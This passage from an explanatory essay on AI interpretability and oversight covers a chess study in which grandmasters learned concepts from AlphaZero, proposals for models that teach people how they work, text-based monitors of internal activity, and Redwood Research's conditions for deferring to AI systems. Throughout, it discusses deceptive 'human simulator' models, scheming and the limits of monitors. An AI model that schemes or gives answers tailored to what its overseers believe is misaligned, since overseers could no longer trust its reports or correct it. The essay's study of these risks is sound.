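Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then worked on three or four concepts each. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or an explanation for any concept. Each test had four puzzles per concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

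| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so several moves later White could give up its queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

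Chess players already know about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but they were not used to combining them in this way. One grandmaster called a related idea in another puzzle useful but "not natural". Even Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only roughly, so whatever the grandmasters learned, they learned from examples.

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes in that pattern imply at least 0.32. Even with an error of 0.32, the gain is probably not due to chance. But no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set may have been easier, or the first may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, as Schut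 and colleagues acknowledge.

The study therefore gives modest evidence that people can learn some of a machine's ideas without having words for them. The pupils were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had chosen concepts that were easy to teach another program. Nobody knows how many of AlphaZero's useful ideas are beyond even these players.

### Models that teach

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero anything. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept that one of them failed to learn and suggests more interactive teaching. Been Kim, who worked on that study, develops the suggestion with colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). They propose that language models should actively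 teach people how the models work. The model would track what the learner understands and choose the next step accordingly, instead of waiting for the right question.

In one imagined lesson, a chess model detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvres. It generates puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and the player asks questions while working on them. The model might also need new words. If its idea of a good answer differs from people's, a separate word for the model's idea would let both sides discuss the difference.

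To test whether the lesson worked, Kim and colleagues would ask the learner to predict how the model will classify new cases. Once the agent that answers her emails has explained which ones it passes on to her, the bakery owner could predict what it will do with the next hundred. She would have to compare her score with the score from a simple guess, because if the agent passes on only one email in ten, she would score 90% by always predicting that it will answer.

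Predictability is a poor test of honesty, though. The vault's owner could very easily predict a human simulator, since it always gives the answer she already believes.

Kim and colleagues accept that their approach suits cooperative models and may miss important behaviour in deceptive ones. Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its behaviour, just as fluent speakers often can't state the grammar of their language. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could alter a model's internal activity while it generates an explanation, and look for conflicts between the explanation and the effects of the change. They report no experiment, so their proposal still needs the kind of test that Schut and colleagues gave theirs.

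### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can also try to read a model's activity without relying on the model to teach them. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity, which consists of numbers, into ordinary text, using what the company calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to convert its input into another form, in this case text, and then rebuild the input from that form.

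Rebuilding gives such a method some protection against the human simulator. If the text about the vault described only what a person would believe, it would leave out the false picture, and nobody could rebuild the predictor's activity accurately from it. But a model might learn to use familiar words in unfamiliar senses, so that the rebuilding would succeed even though the owner misunderstood the text. If an idea had no human counterpart, the model could use only the nearest available words.

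In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but is making progress on translating internal activity into text. Tools of this kind are the basis of monitors that the company already runs on deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

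In the same update, the team shifts from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. That team now prefers methods that researchers can test on current models, using tasks clearly linked to safety.

These monitors matter more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Researchers can test the monitors on tricks they set up themselves, such as a false picture in front of a camera, because they know what the text should mention. When a model uses an idea that people lack, researchers have no known answer to check the text against.

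### Doing without, or deferring

When an overseer cannot put an idea into her own terms, she can either forbid the system to act on it or trust the system. If she forbids it, she may lose something like the ants' antifungal and never find out what she lost. Her competitors may also be less cautious. Christiano and colleagues worry that if systems with incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, somebody will use them despite the risk.

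For many decisions, the bakery owner can trust the system a little at a time. Suppose the agent forecasts how much flour she will need, using patterns in two years of orders that match no concept she has. She can follow the forecast for a month and count what she throws away. If the forecast is bad, she loses a few sacks. She should not test the agent this way on which allergy warnings to print, because a missing warning could kill a customer before she found the mistake.

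The most ambitious form of trust would be to let AI systems manage the development of their own successors. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what this would require. It uses "deferring" to mean that AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning better systems, handle outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. Redwood expects people to find this increasingly hard to avoid as AI improves, but thinks that deferring in a hurry would be hugely risky and that more time for safety work would be much better.

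Its main conditions are as follows:

- The systems must not be scheming.
- They must do honest, competent work even on vague and philosophical tasks that people can't check, and they need good judgment where feedback is poor or absent.
- They should be only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no more capable in kind than top human experts, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.
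- They must remain open to correction by some group of people, who keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

People could also defer on some tasks and retain control of others. If the systems were trustworthy in everything except strategy, for example, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems were ready.

Redwood Research doesn't require the first systems to be perfect, because it hopes they would make their successors more trustworthy than themselves. If every handover to a new generation carried a 5% risk of disaster, ten handovers would all succeed about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If the risk instead started at 5% and halved with each handover, that figure would rise to about 90%. Redwood Research tentatively estimates that systems that start out well have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about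 a month's lead over outside dangers. It admits that it is unclear how this self-improvement would work or how hard it would be to start.

The cap on capability should also keep the systems' ideas closer to people's, at least at first. But people would have to establish that a system works honestly on tasks they can't check by watching it on tasks they can, the same inference that worries Carlsmith. Redwood Research counts scheming as a large part of the difficulty, but mostly sets it aside in this discussion and assumes that someone has dealt with it separately.

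Conitzer thinks that whether people should defer to an AI on values may depend on whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligent system is more likely than people to discover them, and people might feel safer relying on it. They might still dislike what it found, for instance that humanity should gradually die out and make way for a society of lizards. If there are no such facts, the system would have only people's limited instructions to guide it in situations they never imagined.

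Redwood Research avoids part of this problem by leaving the long-run decisions to people. But those people would have to choose among options that the systems had found and described. The user of the question tree was in a similar position when the system skipped a choice without her knowing, though she could at least have understood the choice if someone had told her about it.
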